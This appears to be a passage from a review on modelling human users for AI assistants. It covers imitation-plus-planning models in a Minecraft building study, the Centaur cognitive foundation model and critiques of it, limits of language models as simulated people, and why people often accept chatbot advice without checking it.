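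The researchers compared eight user models, four of which appear below. The prediction error measures how low a probability a model assigned to the actions people took when building alone.

| User model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Seeks reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
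| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, while an error of 6.85 means a probability of about 0.1%. The first model in the table predicted people worst. It approximates the choice rule with equal defaults, which the goal-only assistant usually assumes.

The imitation models learned from just 18 building sessions by five people. They predicted the next action well but built too slowly on their own, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined imitation with planning. The combined model searches for actions that earn reward, but favours those to which the imitation model gives a high probability. It predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation did, and built at close to human speed.

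The assistant plans by simulating possible futures, much as De Peuter and Kaski's does. A neural network estimates, from everything that has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. In each simulation, the assistant tries an action, draws the player's response from these estimates, and scores the result by averaging over the houses the player might want. It then favours the actions it tried most often, since the search keeps returning to promising ones. A standard learning method that did not separate prediction from planning hardly helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few.

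Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others.

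Laidlaw and colleagues also trained one assistant on each of the eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on reward-seeking models did worst, but this comparison used only simulated players. The people in the study played with only the assistant trained on imitation and planning combined. The evidence from real people shows that reward-seeking models predict people badly, but it does not show how much worse an assistant trained on them would be.

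### What a learned predictor hides

A player may build slowly because she struggles with the controls, forgets the blueprint, or thinks carefully about each block. An imitation model can predict the slowness without distinguishing these causes. When the researchers removed the model's memory of earlier steps, its prediction error rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and they suggest that such a memory can help a model capture differences in skill. But nothing in the model is labelled "skill" or "forgetting", so an assistant can't use it to decide whether to remind the player of the blueprint or place the awkward blocks for her, and a designer can't check whether the model distinguishes the causes correctly.

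The model is also tied to its task. A network that outputs Minecraft actions cannot be used in a vocabulary tutor, but a forgetting rate learned in Minecraft could at least be tried there. Explicit factors such as this rate may still fail to transfer, and a designer can leave out the most important one.

A predictor trained on many tasks might generalize better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They started from an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, and added adjustable parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

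In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also kept its advantage when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a game with two options gained a third. In logical reasoning, which its training data excluded, it predicted people's behaviour better than the original Llama did. So a learned predictor can work on new tasks, at least among laboratory experiments that can be described in words.

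### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

A model that predicts each next choice well can still behave unrealistically when it simulates many choices in a row. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 50 times and then, when its payouts fall, plays a different machine 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines.

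*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in Centaur. Centaur played a game with two machines, one that paid out 80% of the time and one that paid out 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. It adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The original Llama predicted individual choices in this game less accurately, but its own play changed more realistically after the swap.

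The two teams disagree about another game, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left.

An assistant that has just watched someone act only has to predict her next response. To plan several suggestions ahead, it has to simulate her responses to situations she hasn't met yet, and each simulated response affects the next. Centaur's weakness would matter most in such simulations, as it did for the Minecraft imitation models that built too slowly.

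Another criticism is that Centaur may rely on patterns in people's answers instead of understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". In all four, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. It ignored the order, which a person would presumably have followed. But its predictions were significantly worse than with the original instructions, so it did make some use of them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. That is a serious gap if an assistant is supposed to learn about those limits from Centaur.

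### Language models as simulated people

Training or testing an assistant with real people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in their place. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a future chatbot could learn to help by practising on a language model that plays a person with a task. If the simulated person is more capable or more easily led than real users are, the chatbot will learn to help people unlike them.

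Cherep and colleagues had eight models play the basket game that Callaway and colleagues had used to study nudges. When one basket was labelled as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Suggestions made after a choice had more mixed effects, and two models accepted them less often than people did. Examples of human play made some models gather information more like people do, but did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. A designer who tested a default on these models would probably overestimate its effect on people.

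Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also respond strongly to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. Some prompts included a pleasure cue, such as describing the purchase as a treat, and others a practical cue, such as describing it as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a pleasure cue as after a practical one.

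People's choices shift in the same direction. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that this happens because thoughts of pleasure make people care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue that the researchers could analyse. A simulated shopper can therefore respond to a nudge as a person would but react differently to a price change.

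Telling a model to play someone with limited abilities doesn't reliably limit it. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models playing young readers still easily combined information from a whole text. The paper proposes a simulator that can reason only about what fits in a small working memory, which amounts to putting an explicit θ back into the model. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* similarly builds in habit, giving each simulated person a selection from 571 everyday habits and weighing them against goals with a formula based on Miller and colleagues' arbiter.

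That work included studies in which 94 participants judged how believable the behaviour was. But believability is a weak test of accuracy, because people overestimate how rational others are.

The reasons simulated respondents give can also be wrong. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a person who doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough. A simulated respondent may instead list the natural ingredients as an attraction, because the product description presents them that way. An assistant that practised on such respondents would encounter too few of real people's objections.

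Some researchers are more optimistic. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) argues that recent versions of Centaur can simulate particular kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, but that researchers must keep checking simulators against new human data. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that language models reproduce rational human behaviour but not people's departures from it. If so, the models can reliably stand in for people only where those departures are small, which is where an assistant that accounts for these factors is least useful.

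### The effort of checking an answer

Effort also affects whether people check a chatbot's advice. Suppose a bad route would lose the commuter 20 minutes, and a check would catch a bad route 80% of the time but take as much effort as two minutes of driving. If she believes the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, she expects a check to save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, which isn't worth the effort. Checking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chatbot is wrong more than 12.5% of the time. She may therefore accept bad advice without being careless, particularly if she overestimates how reliable the chatbot is.

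*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, on how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. Participants answered reasoning problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), some could consult a chatbot but did not know that the researchers had programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Participants accepted the wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

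In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The commuter's calculation predicts this rise, since the bonus makes errors more expensive and the feedback shows how common they are. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

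Effort is probably only part of the explanation. Shaw and Nave found that people who get less enjoyment from thinking deferred to the chatbot more, as one would expect if they were avoiding effort. But people who trusted AI more also deferred more, as did people with lower reasoning scores, who may have been less able to spot the errors.

Clearer evidence that effort affects decisions comes from the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where extra work made people less likely to correct wrong suggestions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that when a language model explained the AI's answers, people relied more on the AI for lists and summaries than for single facts, which are easier to check. The paper suggests that they were avoiding effort.

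Tools that make checking easier may not be enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but they still agreed with a wrong chatbot more often when its manner was warm. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that checking in everyday conversations is quick enough to become a routine that has little to do with trust. People also sometimes reject good advice.

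Unchecked acceptance also makes it harder for an assistant to learn someone's goal. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a suggestion suits the commuter. She examines only one suggestion in five, accepts it only if it suits her, and accepts all the others without looking. Her acceptance should raise the assistant's estimate only to 56%. An assistant that assumed she examined every suggestion would become certain that this one suited her and would recommend more of the same. If a check took half a minute's effort instead of two minutes', it would be worthwhile even at a 5% error rate, and the assistant would learn more from her acceptances about what she wants.
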